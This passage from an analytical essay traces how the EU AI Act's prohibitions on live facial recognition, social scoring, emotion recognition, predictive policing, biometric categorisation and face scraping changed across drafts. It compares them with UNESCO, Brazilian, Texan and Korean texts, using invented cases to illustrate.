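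Parliament wanted a tighter ban, so it probably won the stricter details, but the drafts do not show who proposed each one. The clearest concessions to it are the impact assessment and the registration duty, which were part of the trade in November and had not been conditions of police use in the Commission's version of the ban. Parliament also gained new bans on other biometric uses, such as building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet.

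According to European Sources Online, Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024, the Council approved it on 21 May, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July.

### The ban in each version

| Version | Conduct banned | Actors bound | Exceptions | Offence threshold | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked White Paper, January 2020 | Facial recognition in public places, for 3–5 years | Public and private actors | Security projects, research | None stated | None stated |
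| White Paper, February 2020 | None | None | – | – | – |
| Leaked regulation, April 2021 | Indiscriminate surveillance of everyone | Everyone | Public authorities protecting public security | None | Separate licence from a data protection authority for biometric identification |
| Commission, April 2021 | Live identification in public places | Police | Victims and missing children; threats to life and attacks; suspects | 32 kinds of offence, maximum sentence of 3 years or more | Court or independent authority; no deadline in urgent cases |
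| Council, December 2022 | The same, except in prisons and border areas | Police | The Commission's, plus threats to health and identity checks | Certain types of offence | Looser after the changes of 2021 |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Live identification in public places | Everyone | None | None | None, as no use was lawful |
| Council's trilogue text, December 2023 | Live identification in public places | Police | Victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation; threats and attacks; wanted people | 19 kinds, 4 years or more | Court; request within 48 hours in urgent cases |
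| Trilogue deal, December 2023 | Live identification in public places | Police | Victims; terrorism; suspects of serious crimes | A strictly defined list | Court |
| Final Act, 2024 | The same, except in prisons and at border control | Police | Victims and missing people; threats and attacks; suspects | 16 kinds, 4 years or more | Court or independent authority; request within 24 hours in urgent cases |

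### How an exception works

In an invented case, police are looking for a man they suspect of trafficking women. They have a photograph of him, and an informant tells them the suspect will pass through the central station on Friday afternoon. To use live facial recognition, the police have to take the following steps.

1. They check that their country has a law that allows live identification for this purpose and this offence. If it has none, they cannot go on.
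2. They check the offence. Trafficking in people is in Annex II, the Act's list of 16 kinds of crime, and in this country it carries up to ten years in prison, well above the minimum of four. If the man were suspected of fraud, they would have to stop here, however long the sentence. Under the Commission's proposal they could have continued, because the arrest warrant law includes fraud.
3. They limit the search to him. The law firm Heuking (2024) explains that police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific wanted individual, so they cannot switch it on to see who turns up.
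4. They assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.
5. They ask a court or an independent authority for permission. As the summary in *Prohibited AI Practices* explains, the use must be necessary and proportionate, with limits on time, place and the people concerned. Here that could mean one man, the station's main entrances and the hours from noon to six.
6. If the informant calls when the man is already on the train, they can start at once but must request permission within 24 hours. The recital that DATUREX reproduces adds that after a refusal they must stop immediately and delete the data.
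7. If the system reports a match, an officer checks it. Police cannot take a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of the system's output alone.

The last step matters because the system can flag more innocent people than suspects. Suppose 60,000 people walk past the cameras that afternoon and the system wrongly matches one person in 10,000. It would then flag about six innocent travellers and at most one trafficker. The Act generally requires two people to confirm such a match, but national law can waive this requirement for police where it would be disproportionate.

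The steps protect the six travellers fairly well, at least on paper. They do less for the other travellers. To find the one man named in the permission, the system has to scan the face of everyone who walks through the entrance.

### Missing children, attacks and the cameras needed to find them

The case for exceptions is easiest to make with a missing child. The parents have a photograph, the first hours are critical, and officers cannot watch every station platform in a city. A flat ban would forbid police to use a tool that might find the child, and few politicians would want to defend that decision afterwards. A known terrorist suspect on the way to an attack raises the same problem with more lives at stake. Supporters can add that a judge or independent authority checks each use and that no country has to allow these exceptions.

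But police can use live identification only where cameras and matching software are already in place. For the trafficker at the station, a few portable cameras set up in advance might be enough. Nobody knows where a missing child will be, so that exception is most useful if the equipment is nearly everywhere. The exceptions that people sympathize with most therefore require the largest network. The Act does not prevent a city from building one, because it bans only the use of live identification, not the sale or installation of the systems.

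The exceptions undermine one of the Commission's own reasons for the ban, which is that live facial recognition can deter people from protesting. People at a protest cannot tell by looking at a camera whether the matching software is running or whether a court has approved it. If they stay away because it might be running, the ban has failed to prevent that harm, even if police never switch the system on.

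The objection also has a weak point, because governments would have a reason to install much of the same equipment even if the ban on live identification had no exceptions. Many stations already have ordinary cameras, and police can still search the recordings afterwards under the rules for high-risk systems. Parliament's version would have removed one reason to build the network but left others.

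The argument from terrorist attacks also seems weaker than it first sounds, because the software recognises only people whose faces are in the database and so cannot help against an attacker whom police have not identified. The case of the missing child is stronger in principle, but it is harder to judge because the Commission's recitals give no figures on how many children live identification finds that ordinary police work would not.

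The need to find abducted children or prevent imminent attacks doesn't justify the exception for suspects. Police would probably use that exception most, because suspects in 16 kinds of crime are far more common than abducted children or imminent attacks. A ban with exceptions only for missing people and attacks would have met most of the public case for flexibility, but none of the institutions adopted that position.

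Experts disagree about how much the exceptions will matter. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exceptions will have little practical impact, because national constitutions and other laws still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was less confident, because oversight mostly starts after a violation and the people affected are often unable to complain. Both could be right in different countries, since much depends on national law.

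### The advantage of the first draft

The exceptions in the final Act closely follow the Commission's proposal of April 2021. They have the same three purposes, and the phrase "specific, substantial and imminent threat" appears unchanged in the proposal, the Council's trilogue text and the Act. The Act also keeps the Commission's decisions to ban only the use of live facial recognition by police and to let member states choose whether to allow the exceptions. The negotiations mostly changed numbers, deadlines and procedure.

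The trilogue table helps to explain this. The Commission and Council columns each listed exceptions, while Parliament's column showed them deleted. A compromise between a list and a deletion is usually a shorter list, and the only wording available was what Parliament had tried to remove, because Parliament had not adopted a narrower list as a fallback. When its negotiators gave up the flat ban, they had to bargain over how many crimes and how many hours to allow.

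Schelling's argument about limits fits quite well here, because "no exceptions" was the only position that stood out from the others. Once it was gone, the choice between three, four and five years was a matter of degree, and the negotiators settled on four.

Allowing one exception mostly did not make the next harder to refuse, although his argument also suggests that it would. The number of exceptions stayed at three, the Council's exception for identity checks failed, and the list of offences fell from 32 to 16. Parliament's demand for a flat ban may have contributed by making the Commission's text look like the middle position rather than the strict one.

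It is hard to know what would have happened if the Commission had proposed a flat ban. The Council would almost certainly have added some exceptions, because so many governments wanted them. But the governments would have had to write each exception themselves and defend it against the Commission and Parliament, and Parliament would have been supporting the official text instead of trying to rewrite it. The Commission's draft probably affected how wide the exceptions were more than whether there were any.

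### The five survival measures

The banned conduct, live identification in publicly accessible spaces, has hardly changed since April 2021. The one clear loss is the recital on prisons and border control. The ban is much narrower than the 2020 moratorium, which applied to facial recognition in general, including searches in recordings.

Parliament lost most clearly on who the ban covers. The moratorium and Parliament's version both covered companies as well as public bodies, but the Act's ban covers only police and those who act for them. Data protection law still limits what everyone else can do with people's faces.

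The ban still has three exceptions, which are narrower than in the Commission's proposal in most respects: they cover fewer offences, set a higher sentence threshold and a deadline in urgent cases, and require an impact assessment. The wording on missing people is wider, since it now includes adults.

The practices on the list "shall be prohibited", which is the strongest verb available and has not changed since the proposal. For live identification, an "unless" follows in the same sentence, so readers can learn little from the verb alone about what police may do.

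The ban's legal status improved the most, from an option in a leaked policy paper to binding law that has applied since 2 February 2025. Its strength still varies by country, because the ban is complete wherever the national legislature has not passed a law to use the exceptions.

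## Narrower definitions: the ban on social scoring

The EU's ban on social scoring went through the same negotiations as the ban on live facial recognition, but it has no list of exceptions and covers companies as well as public bodies. A UNESCO recommendation, a Brazilian bill and a Texas law all include a version of it. The ban's limits come mostly from how drafters defined social scoring, so bans with this name can differ widely in how much they forbid.

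### What drafters meant by social scoring

Drafters generally use "social scoring" to mean rating people's character or trustworthiness based on their behavior in many parts of life, in a way that leads others to treat them better or worse. The usual example is China's Social Credit System. Brussee, in *China’s social credit score*, quotes European parliamentary debates and online commentary that describe a system in which every action changes a person's score and people whose scores drop too far are sent to re-education. Brussee calls this "more bogeyman than reality" and thinks other surveillance practices, in China and elsewhere, deserve more of the concern.

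China's social credit system is a patchwork of regulations, blacklists and local ratings, with no national score for individuals. MERICS's *China’s Social Credit System in 2021* describes it as the least digitised part of the country's high-tech monitoring. The government has kept private technology companies out of the official system, although Alibaba's Sesame Credit and others run their own trust ratings. Someone who ignores a court judgment can end up on a blacklist and lose the right to buy plane tickets. MERICS also warns that officials could attach the word "credit" to almost anything and punish it disproportionately.

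Drafters were partly banning a system that doesn't exist in the form they imagined. A ban limited to AI would also miss much of the real system, because a blacklist that clerks keep by hand isn't AI.

### How the sentence got into the UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020 to draft a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Paragraph 26 of their *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), finished that May, required the chosen AI method to be proportional to its aim and not to have an "excessive" negative effect on the document's values.

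The experts revised this text after a consultation that produced more than 50,000 comments. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), sent to governments in September, removed the word "excessive" and added that humans should have the final say in life-and-death decisions. It did not mention social scoring or mass surveillance.

UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which government negotiators agreed on 25 June 2021, has a new sentence at the end of paragraph 26: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes."

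The sentence on social scoring was probably added late. In April 2021, the rights group Global Partners Digital reviewed the current draft. Its review, *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), criticises the line on life-and-death decisions in paragraph 26, still in its September wording, and doesn't mention scoring. In August, the group welcomed that the Recommendation "now" referred to it. Between the two, governments had gone through everything from paragraph 26 onwards. On 21 April, the European Commission had published its own proposal to ban social scoring, so a European government may have introduced the idea, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

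UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) shows fairly well what governments cared about. They spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments between the two formal sessions. Russia disliked the term "gender diversity", Russia and Iran had doubts about protecting whistle-blowers, and Japan wanted to leave open whether an AI system could ever have legal personality. The report records all of these concerns but none about scoring or surveillance, although a state could easily have had one included. Delegates dropped some amendments that found no support, so the report may leave out quieter objections.

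All 193 member states, including China, adopted the Recommendation in November 2021, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that some of them were known to use AI for the kind of surveillance the Recommendation advises against. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reported that Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the text, called these technologies invasive but named no country. The newspaper itself reported that China had 16 of the world's 20 most heavily surveilled cities.

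### What "should not" requires of states

The ban on social scoring in UNESCO's Recommendation legally requires very little of states. At Russia's request, the negotiators added that states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought this was already obvious, but none blocked it. UNESCO's constitution requires members to put a recommendation before their competent authorities within a year and to report on what they have done about it, but a government could do both and continue scoring people.

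Paragraph 26 says only that scoring "should not" happen, which is weaker than its earlier requirement that the use of an AI method "must not violate or abuse human rights". The difference makes some sense, because human rights treaties already bind the states that have joined them, and no treaty on social scoring existed.

The Recommendation's lack of a definition of social scoring matters more, because a government can decide that its own ratings are something else. It can also cite paragraph 11, which calls for a "contextual assessment" of what is proportionate when the document's principles are in tension. Global Partners Digital read the new sentence as a call for prohibition, but the sentence discourages social scoring without asking states to ban it.

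The Recommendation may still help people who want a ban. Campaigners can quote it to a government that voted for it, and a legislator proposing a ban can say that 193 countries have already agreed on the principle. But drafters elsewhere could not borrow a definition of social scoring from it, and the most influential definition came from the EU.

### The EU clause from the leak to the final Act

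The version of the AI Act that leaked in April 2021 prohibited "general purpose social scoring", whoever did it. This meant rating people's trustworthiness on a large scale, from their behaviour in several contexts or from their personality. The rating also had to lead to one of two results:

- systematic bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from
- bad treatment out of proportion to the gravity of the person's behaviour

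The EU's expert group attached no such conditions when it asked for a ban on mass-scale scoring in 2019. The conditions narrowed the clause more than any other change, and they were added before the Commission made its official proposal.

In the official proposal, the ban applied only to public authorities and those acting for them, so it did not stop companies from scoring people. In other respects, the Commission broadened the definition. The scoring no longer had to be large-scale, the bad treatment no longer had to be systematic, and "unjustified" treatment now counted as well as disproportionate treatment.

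The Council and Parliament both deleted the limit to public authorities. García Majado explains that private bodies that score people can harm their fundamental rights too. The final clause, Article 5(1)(c), therefore covers a bank or a landlord as well as a ministry. It also covers ratings of groups, and no longer requires the rating to measure trustworthiness. Any evaluation of people over time can fall under the clause if it draws on their social behaviour or personal characteristics and leads to one of the forbidden results.

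From the official proposal onwards, the ban mostly grew. Council slides from 2021 labelled it "absolute". But whoever applies it must decide whether someone's treatment was unjustified or disproportionate, and both words are standards. The condition about unrelated contexts is closer to a rule, though people will also disagree about it, for example over whether paying the rent on time is related to repaying a loan.

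The negotiators also added a recital under which the ban should not affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose. The Council had proposed similar wording in 2022. The recital reassures banks, insurers and benefits offices that the ban isn't aimed at their ordinary work.

### A welfare-fraud score and a credit score

Four invented scores show what each version would forbid. Two belong to a city's benefits office:

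- **Claims only.** The office rates claimants on past overpayments and late forms. A high score means that an officer checks the file.
- **Claims and shopping.** The office adds supermarket purchases and complaints from neighbours. A high score stops the payments until the claimant proves innocence.

The other two belong to a bank:

- **Repayments.** The bank rates applicants on how they repaid earlier loans.
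- **Friends.** The bank rates them on who their friends are on social media, and refuses loans to people with the wrong friends.

| Version | Claims only | Claims and shopping | Repayments | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, 2021 | Each state decides | Each state decides | Each state decides | Each state decides |
| Leaked EU draft, April 2021 | Allowed | Probably banned | Allowed | Probably banned |
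| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Allowed, because the bank is private |
| Final AI Act, 2024 | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Probably banned |

The scores based on claims and repayments are allowed under every EU version of the ban, because the data come from the same context as the decision and the consequences are mild or expected. The Act still regulates both uses, usually as high-risk.

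Adding the shopping data changes the result, because people's purchases then affect their welfare payments. Stopping the payments before anyone has checked the case is probably disproportionate too. Under the leaked draft, the city could have argued that a fraud score has one purpose and so isn't "general purpose" scoring. That argument is much weaker under the final clause, although the city could still try citing the recital on lawful evaluations.

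The Commission's proposal would not have banned a bank from judging borrowers by their friends, but the final Act probably does, because it extends the ban to private actors. The bank's best defence would be that a person's friends predict whether they repay, but an accurate prediction doesn't make friendship and lending related contexts.

Welfare scores that combine data from many sources have already been used. The Dutch government's SyRI system linked records from different agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020 because it violated the right to private life, even though there was no ban on social scoring at the time. The EU clause may therefore add less than it seems to in cases where a court would already step in. It could still spare claimants a long case about proportionality if the data clearly come from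 an unrelated context.

### Brazil: a ban on a universal score

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, introduced bill 2338/2023, a general AI law, in May 2023. It prohibits public authorities from using a "universal score" to rank people by their social behaviour or personality and determine their access to goods, services and public policies, if they do so in an illegitimate or disproportionate way.

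The Senate passed an amended bill on 10 December 2024 that changed much else but left this clause almost as it was. The main difference is that the list of prohibitions now covers developing the systems as well as putting them into operation and using them. In both versions, the ban applies only to public authorities.

The ban is also very narrow. The city that checks shopping records would probably escape it, because a fraud score is not universal. Both bank scores fall outside it because the bank is private. To break the rule, a public body would have to build something close to the popular picture of the Chinese system and then use it unfairly. A government might even argue that its universal score was legitimate and proportionate, so the clause does not fully rule out social scoring.

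The Senate's vote alone does not make the ban law. The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025.

### Texas: from everyone to government bodies

Texas started with the broadest wording. In December 2024 state representative Giovanni Capriglione filed HB 1709, which would have banned developing or deploying AI that rates people by their behaviour or personal characteristics to give them a "social score" or similar valuation. The ban would have applied regardless of how anyone then treated them. Read literally, it could have covered all four invented scores, including the ordinary credit score.

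Capriglione filed a replacement, HB 149, in March 2025, and the governor signed it that June. The law bans social scoring only by government bodies, and it exempts hospital districts and public universities. The ban applies only if the score leads, or is likely to lead, to one of three results. Two of them follow the EU clause, Article 5(1)(c), so closely that the drafters had very likely read it; even the phrase "unjustified or disproportionate" is the same. The third is the violation of a right under state or federal law.

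The EU therefore extended its ban from public authorities to companies, while Texas started with a ban that covered everyone and then removed companies. Under the Texas law, the city could not use its shopping data to stop payments, but this clause would not prevent the bank from continuing to judge people by their friends.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and only after giving an offender 60 days to fix the problem. A claimant who loses benefits because of a score can complain but cannot sue under this law.

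### South Korea: no prohibited practices

South Korea's AI Basic Act has no list of prohibited practices. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before the government imposes fines. The Act puts duties on "high-impact" AI, a category that resembles the EU's high-risk listing and includes loan screening and decisions about public services. All four invented scores would be lawful under the Act, although most or all would be subject to these duties.

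In August 2023 the Korean legislator Ahn Cheol-soo introduced a bill that sorted AI systems into prohibited, high-risk and low-risk categories, much as the EU did. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The next Assembly merged 19 bills into the Basic Act. Civil society groups asked for a prohibited category during that process but did not get one.

So Korean lawmakers had seen the idea and did not adopt it. It is harder to show that they cut a ban on social scoring from the Basic Act, because Ahn's bill expired when the old Assembly's term ended rather than losing a vote on that point. The Assembly wanted a law that would promote the industry as well as regulate it, which probably left little room for a list of bans.

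### Why this ban survives so often

One explanation is that nobody defends social scoring. In the UNESCO negotiations, governments argued for hours over other words but recorded no objection to the sentence on social scoring. In the EU talks, the Council sought exceptions for live facial recognition but agreed with Parliament that the scoring ban should cover more actors. Even China, the country most people associate with the practice, voted for the UNESCO text. Brussee notes that its pledge puzzled people who believed the popular picture of Chinese social scoring.

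The other explanation is that drafters define social scoring to exclude what their own governments and companies already do. Banks score borrowers, insurers score drivers and welfare offices score claimants. The EU conditions and the recital keep most of this scoring outside the ban. Brazil's "universal score" wording excludes nearly all of it, and UNESCO avoided the problem by not defining the term.

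These explanations predict different outcomes for a ban broad enough to catch existing practice. If bans survive because the practice has no defenders, a broad ban should survive about as well as a narrow one. If they survive because they are narrowly defined, somebody will object to a broad ban and it will shrink.

Texas comes closest to testing the explanation based on definitions. The broad wording of HB 1709 disappeared within months, and the version that passed no longer covered companies and added conditions on how people are treated. This favours the explanation, but not decisively. Capriglione cut most of the original bill at the same time, including wide duties on companies that used high-risk AI, so the scoring clause may have shrunk as part of those wider cuts.

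The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines are another example, since the expert group dropped its unqualified statement against scoring by government. The AI Act's extension of the ban to companies covered banks and insurers, but it had little effect on most companies because the ban's conditions already protected ordinary credit and insurance scores.

A lack of defenders isn't enough to get a practice banned. Social scoring had no obvious champion in South Korea either, and the law there still doesn't ban it. Somebody has to want the ban in the text, and others have to find it easy to accept. A narrow definition makes it easier to accept, and probably also explains why social scoring has so few defenders, since hardly anyone recognises their own work in the description.

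The narrow bans still have some value. A ban on something nobody does yet can stop a later government from starting, and it is much easier to pass before an agency or an industry depends on the practice. The EU clause also seems to cover some things that people might do, such as the shopping score, though it is difficult to say the same of Brazil's clause.

### The five survival measures

| Measure | UNESCO, 2021 | Commission, April 2021 | AI Act, 2024 | Brazil's Senate, 2024 | Texas, 2025 |
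|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | "Social scoring", undefined | Rating trustworthiness, if it leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated context, unjustified or disproportionate | Rating people by behaviour or characteristics, with the same conditions | A universal score that decides access to goods, services and policies in an illegitimate or disproportionate way | Much the same as the AI Act, plus scores that violate legal rights |
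| Actors | States, with guidance for companies | Public authorities and those acting for them | Everyone the Act covers | Public authorities | State and local government, except hospital districts and public universities |
| Exceptions | None | None | None in the article; a recital protects lawful evaluation for a specific purpose | None | None |
| Verb | "should not" | "shall be prohibited" | "shall be prohibited" | "are prohibited" | "may not" |
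| Legal status | Voluntary | Proposal | Binding; applies since 2 February 2025 | Bill passed by one chamber | Binding since 1 January 2026 |

The row on exceptions makes the scoring ban look stricter than the ban on live facial recognition, which has three, because it leaves out the conditions in the definition. Those conditions narrow the ban much as exceptions do elsewhere, and they are harder on the person who complains. Article 5(1)(c) does not require a benefits office to get permission before it starts scoring claimants, whereas police need permission to use live facial recognition. Someone else has to notice the score, find out which data went into it and argue that the resulting treatment was unjustified.

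## From banned to regulated: emotion recognition, predictive policing and face searches in recordings

The Commission's proposal already included bans on live facial recognition and social scoring. The European Parliament added five more in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* page. The new bans covered emotion recognition, predictive policing, biometric categorisation by sensitive traits (working out someone's religion from their face, for example), face searches in recordings, and face databases built from images scraped off the internet. García Majado notes that the Council proposed no new bans.

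The scraping ban became law almost unchanged. The negotiators narrowed the bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing and biometric categorisation, and classified much of what they removed as high-risk. They dropped the ban on face searches in recordings altogether.

### How the transfer works

The Council's trilogue text of December 2023, which Henning published, narrows three of Parliament's bans and lists much of what they no longer cover as high-risk uses. Both sides could call this a success, because Parliament had won bans that the Commission never proposed, and governments could tell their police that most of these tools would stay lawful.

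The Commission originally proposed high-risk status for police systems that predict whether someone will offend, and Parliament reused much of that entry in its ban. The Council then asked to move it back to the high-risk list. The final Act is therefore less strict than the text Parliament voted for but stricter than the Commission's proposal, so people who disagree about whether these bans eroded may just be comparing the Act with different drafts.

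The Council also moved towards Parliament before the last round of negotiations. In 2022, a compromise by the Czech presidency removed biometric categorisation even from the high-risk list, according to Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act, delist biometric categorization as high-risk*. Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues* reported that, by autumn 2023, leaked documents showed the Council was somewhat open to banning it, and to banning emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools.

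### Emotion recognition: a limit on places

The European Parliament voted to ban systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in four areas: law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. The Council's text dropped the first two areas and added an exception for medical or safety reasons. The final clause, Article 5(1)(f), follows the Council almost word for word, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But the Act also bans selling these systems for this purpose, as Parliament wanted, whereas the Council would have banned only their use.

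Emotion recognition elsewhere is generally high-risk. Police may wear cameras that judge from people's faces and posture whether they are about to start a fight, if other law allows it. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page classes these cameras as high-risk, along with software that tracks the emotions of a call centre's customers. But a call centre may not use voice analysis to track whether its staff are angry, an example in CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*. Parliament's ban would have covered the police cameras but not the customer software, since it never extended to shops and services.

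García Majado finds it hard to justify banning emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but not at borders. The recital behind the ban cites the technology's unreliability and the power employers and schools have over the people they would use it on. The technology is no more reliable at a border, and the imbalance of power there is greater.

The line between banned and regulated uses is easier to explain by who objected. Governments, which had seats in the trilogue, kept emotion recognition for their police and border guards. The industry group Digitaleurope also opposed a ban, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act exemptions, cut-outs and broad mandates top issues*, but employers lost the technology.

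### Predictive policing: what "solely" applies to

Parliament's ban had no exceptions. It covered any system that uses a profile of a person, or traits such as personality, location or past crimes, to assess someone's risk of offending or reoffending or to predict a criminal or administrative offence.

The Council generally argued that predictive policing should be classed as high-risk rather than banned. In December it offered a very narrow ban, under which police could not put someone under investigation "solely based on the prediction of the AI system" without reasonable suspicion and without a meaningful human assessment. The ban would probably not have applied if an officer had reviewed the prediction properly. According to Fair Trials' *Partial ban on predictive policing included in final EU AI Act*, an earlier Council compromise was so vague that it would not have stopped any of the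 discriminatory systems then in use in Europe.

The final clause, Article 5(1)(d), bans predicting that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. The Council's version also used "solely", but to describe how police reach a decision, whereas the Act uses it to describe what the prediction is based on. The Act's exception for systems that support a human assessment applies only if that assessment already rests on objective facts directly linked to a crime. García Majado is right that the negotiators weakened Parliament's ban, but the result is considerably stronger than the Council's version.

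The word "solely" also separates banned systems from high-risk ones. Suppose a police force scores every adult in a town for burglary risk, using their age, debts and job history. This is banned, because nothing connects these people to a burglary. If the force scores teenagers it has just detained, to estimate whether they will reoffend, the system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives nearly this example and explains that after an arrest there are "verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". Some of those teenagers will be innocent, so a suspicion may be enough to move a system from banned to high-risk.

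Systems that predict where crimes will happen, without scoring individuals, are on neither list. Fair Trials objects that police across Europe use them widely and that they reinforce racism. But Parliament may not have lost a ban on them in the trilogue, because its own ban depended on profiling people or assessing their traits, and a map based only on past burglaries does neither.

The high-risk list also shrank in places. The Council proposed deleting an entry on crime analytics, software that searches large data sets for hidden links between people. The Commission now treats software that links crimes into a series as not high-risk, even when it uses descriptions of suspects.

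García Majado thinks some loosening was predictable because several member states already used predictive policing. Those governments were protecting systems they had already bought.

### Biometric categorisation: a closed list of traits

Parliament voted to ban systems that categorise people "according to sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics", or by inferring those attributes or characteristics. The ban's only exception was for approved therapy with the person's consent.

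The Council replaced the general phrase with a list: race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, and sexual life or orientation. It also wanted an exception where one of these traits was directly linked to a specific crime or threat, such as a religiously motivated attack.

Article 5(1)(g) keeps the list but not that exception. Henning, relying on the first reports of the deal, wrote that Parliament seemed to have won this point. The final wording is less clear, because the ban "does not cover" labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read broadly, the law enforcement clause gives police more room than the Council had asked for, since it requires no link to a crime. But a recital uses the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour, which supports a narrower reading.

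The general phrase Parliament had used for its ban survived in the high-risk list instead. The entry reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I* covers categorisation "according to sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics", the same words as in the ban.

A shop that guesses customers' religion from their faces breaks the ban, while a hospital system that sorts patients by stage of disease from the way they walk is high-risk. Guessing a customer's gender from their typing to choose adverts is neither banned nor high-risk, because the Commission interprets "sensitive or protected" using a list in data protection law that leaves out gender. Amnesty International had understood Parliament's ban to cover gender.

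One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is surprisingly close to a banned practice. Airport cameras sort passengers into categories based partly on their inferred ethnic origin, and the airport uses the results for purposes such as aggregated passenger profiles. The Commission doesn't explain why it didn't treat this as inferring race, but the reason may be that the ban covers only systems that "categorise individually".

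### Face searches in recordings: a ban among the duties

Parliament's ban on face searches in recordings of public places always had an exception. Law enforcement could have run such a search if a judge had approved it in advance and it was strictly necessary to investigate a specific serious crime that had already taken place. Private companies could not have used this exception.

The Council replied, "High-risk use case only". Anyone using the technology would also have had to notify two regulators, and countries could have passed stricter laws.

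Article 5 of the final Act does not ban face searches in recordings. The Act classes them as high-risk and sets the conditions for police among the duties of those who use high-risk systems, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Police searching for a particular suspect or convicted person must ask a court or an administrative authority for permission within 48 hours at the latest. They don't need permission for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on facts linked to the offence.

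If a street camera records a burglar's face, police can run the image through a database once to get a name without asking anyone's permission. They do need permission to search a month of station recordings for him afterwards. Parliament would have required a judge's approval for both searches, and would probably have barred them for an ordinary burglary, because its exception covered only crimes on a treaty list, such as terrorism and trafficking.

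The first reports of the deal, as Henning relays them, limited these face searches to people convicted or suspected of a serious crime, but Article 26 refers only to "a criminal offence". Either the reports were imprecise or "serious" was dropped in the technical drafting that followed.

The paragraph does prohibit police from using these systems in an untargeted way, without any link to a crime, a threat of one, a criminal proceeding or a missing person. Scanning recordings of a peaceful march to list who attended would break this rule. Its wording, "in no case", is as firm as anything in Article 5, but because it sits outside that article, it takes effect later. The Article 5 bans discussed here have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for these high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft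 guidelines high risk AI systems*. Until then, people at such a march have to rely on data protection law and national rules.

### Why the scraping ban survived

Parliament's fifth ban covered AI systems that build or enlarge face databases by "untargeted scraping", which means collecting pictures of faces in bulk from the internet or security cameras. The Council accepted the wording and added only a bracketed note, "in line with EU data protection law". The final clause, Article 5(1)(e), omits that note and differs from Parliament's text only by a few words about putting a system into service "for this specific purpose".

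Governments gave up little by agreeing to this ban. Police can still keep databases of suspects' photographs, because collecting those is not untargeted scraping. Data protection law already restricted untargeted scraping, as the Council's bracket implies. AI bans in general tend to cover practices on which older law has settled most of the argument.

The scraping ban was also narrow before negotiations began. According to the law firm Wiggin, it does not cover voice samples, or face images that a developer collects to train a model without identifying anyone. The Council could split the emotion recognition ban by keeping it for offices and removing it for police stations. The scraping ban was harder to split, and the Council's high-risk list had no entry for any uses removed from it. These features may have mattered less to the ban's survival than the fact that no government wanted the practice,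 but the two explanations are hard to separate when only one ban survived.

Even so, the ban covers building the database more clearly than searching it. The Commission's high-risk examples include identifying someone by comparing a picture with internet images that have been "indexed in a database". That database may be lawful, but the Commission doesn't say in the example how it would have been built.

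### Do duties protect more people than a ban?

García Majado points out that more prohibition doesn't necessarily protect people's rights better. A ban doesn't cover conduct just outside its wording, while high-risk duties can apply to a much wider range of related conduct. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. It must generally tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them, although police follow separate rules on this. Companies can decide for themselves that some minor tools aren't high-risk, but they can't exempt tools that profile people, which include most predictive policing tools.

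Listing a practice as high-risk does not make it lawful. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state this for biometrics, policing and migration, where the list covers AI systems only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other law.

In a November 2023 letter, published as ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), civil society groups warned that partial bans were "likely to legitimise rather than limit" surveillance. The Act's design partly supports this concern. Under the Commission's proposal, high-risk systems would carry the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, so that they could "move freely within the internal market", and member states should not create unjustified obstacles. A police force may well take the mark as approval of the practice, when it only shows that the product meets the requirements.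 A country that wants to ban emotion recognition in shops may also have to explain why its ban isn't an obstacle to trade. For face searches in recordings, however, Article 26 expressly allows stricter national laws.

People can often evade regulatory duties in the same way they would evade a ban, which weakens evasion as an argument against bans. The Commission counts fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so a company that sells its emotion detector as a fatigue monitor can avoid both the list of banned uses and the list of regulated ones. If the product does infer emotions, the new label shouldn't exempt it from either rule, but a regulator has to catch it in both cases.

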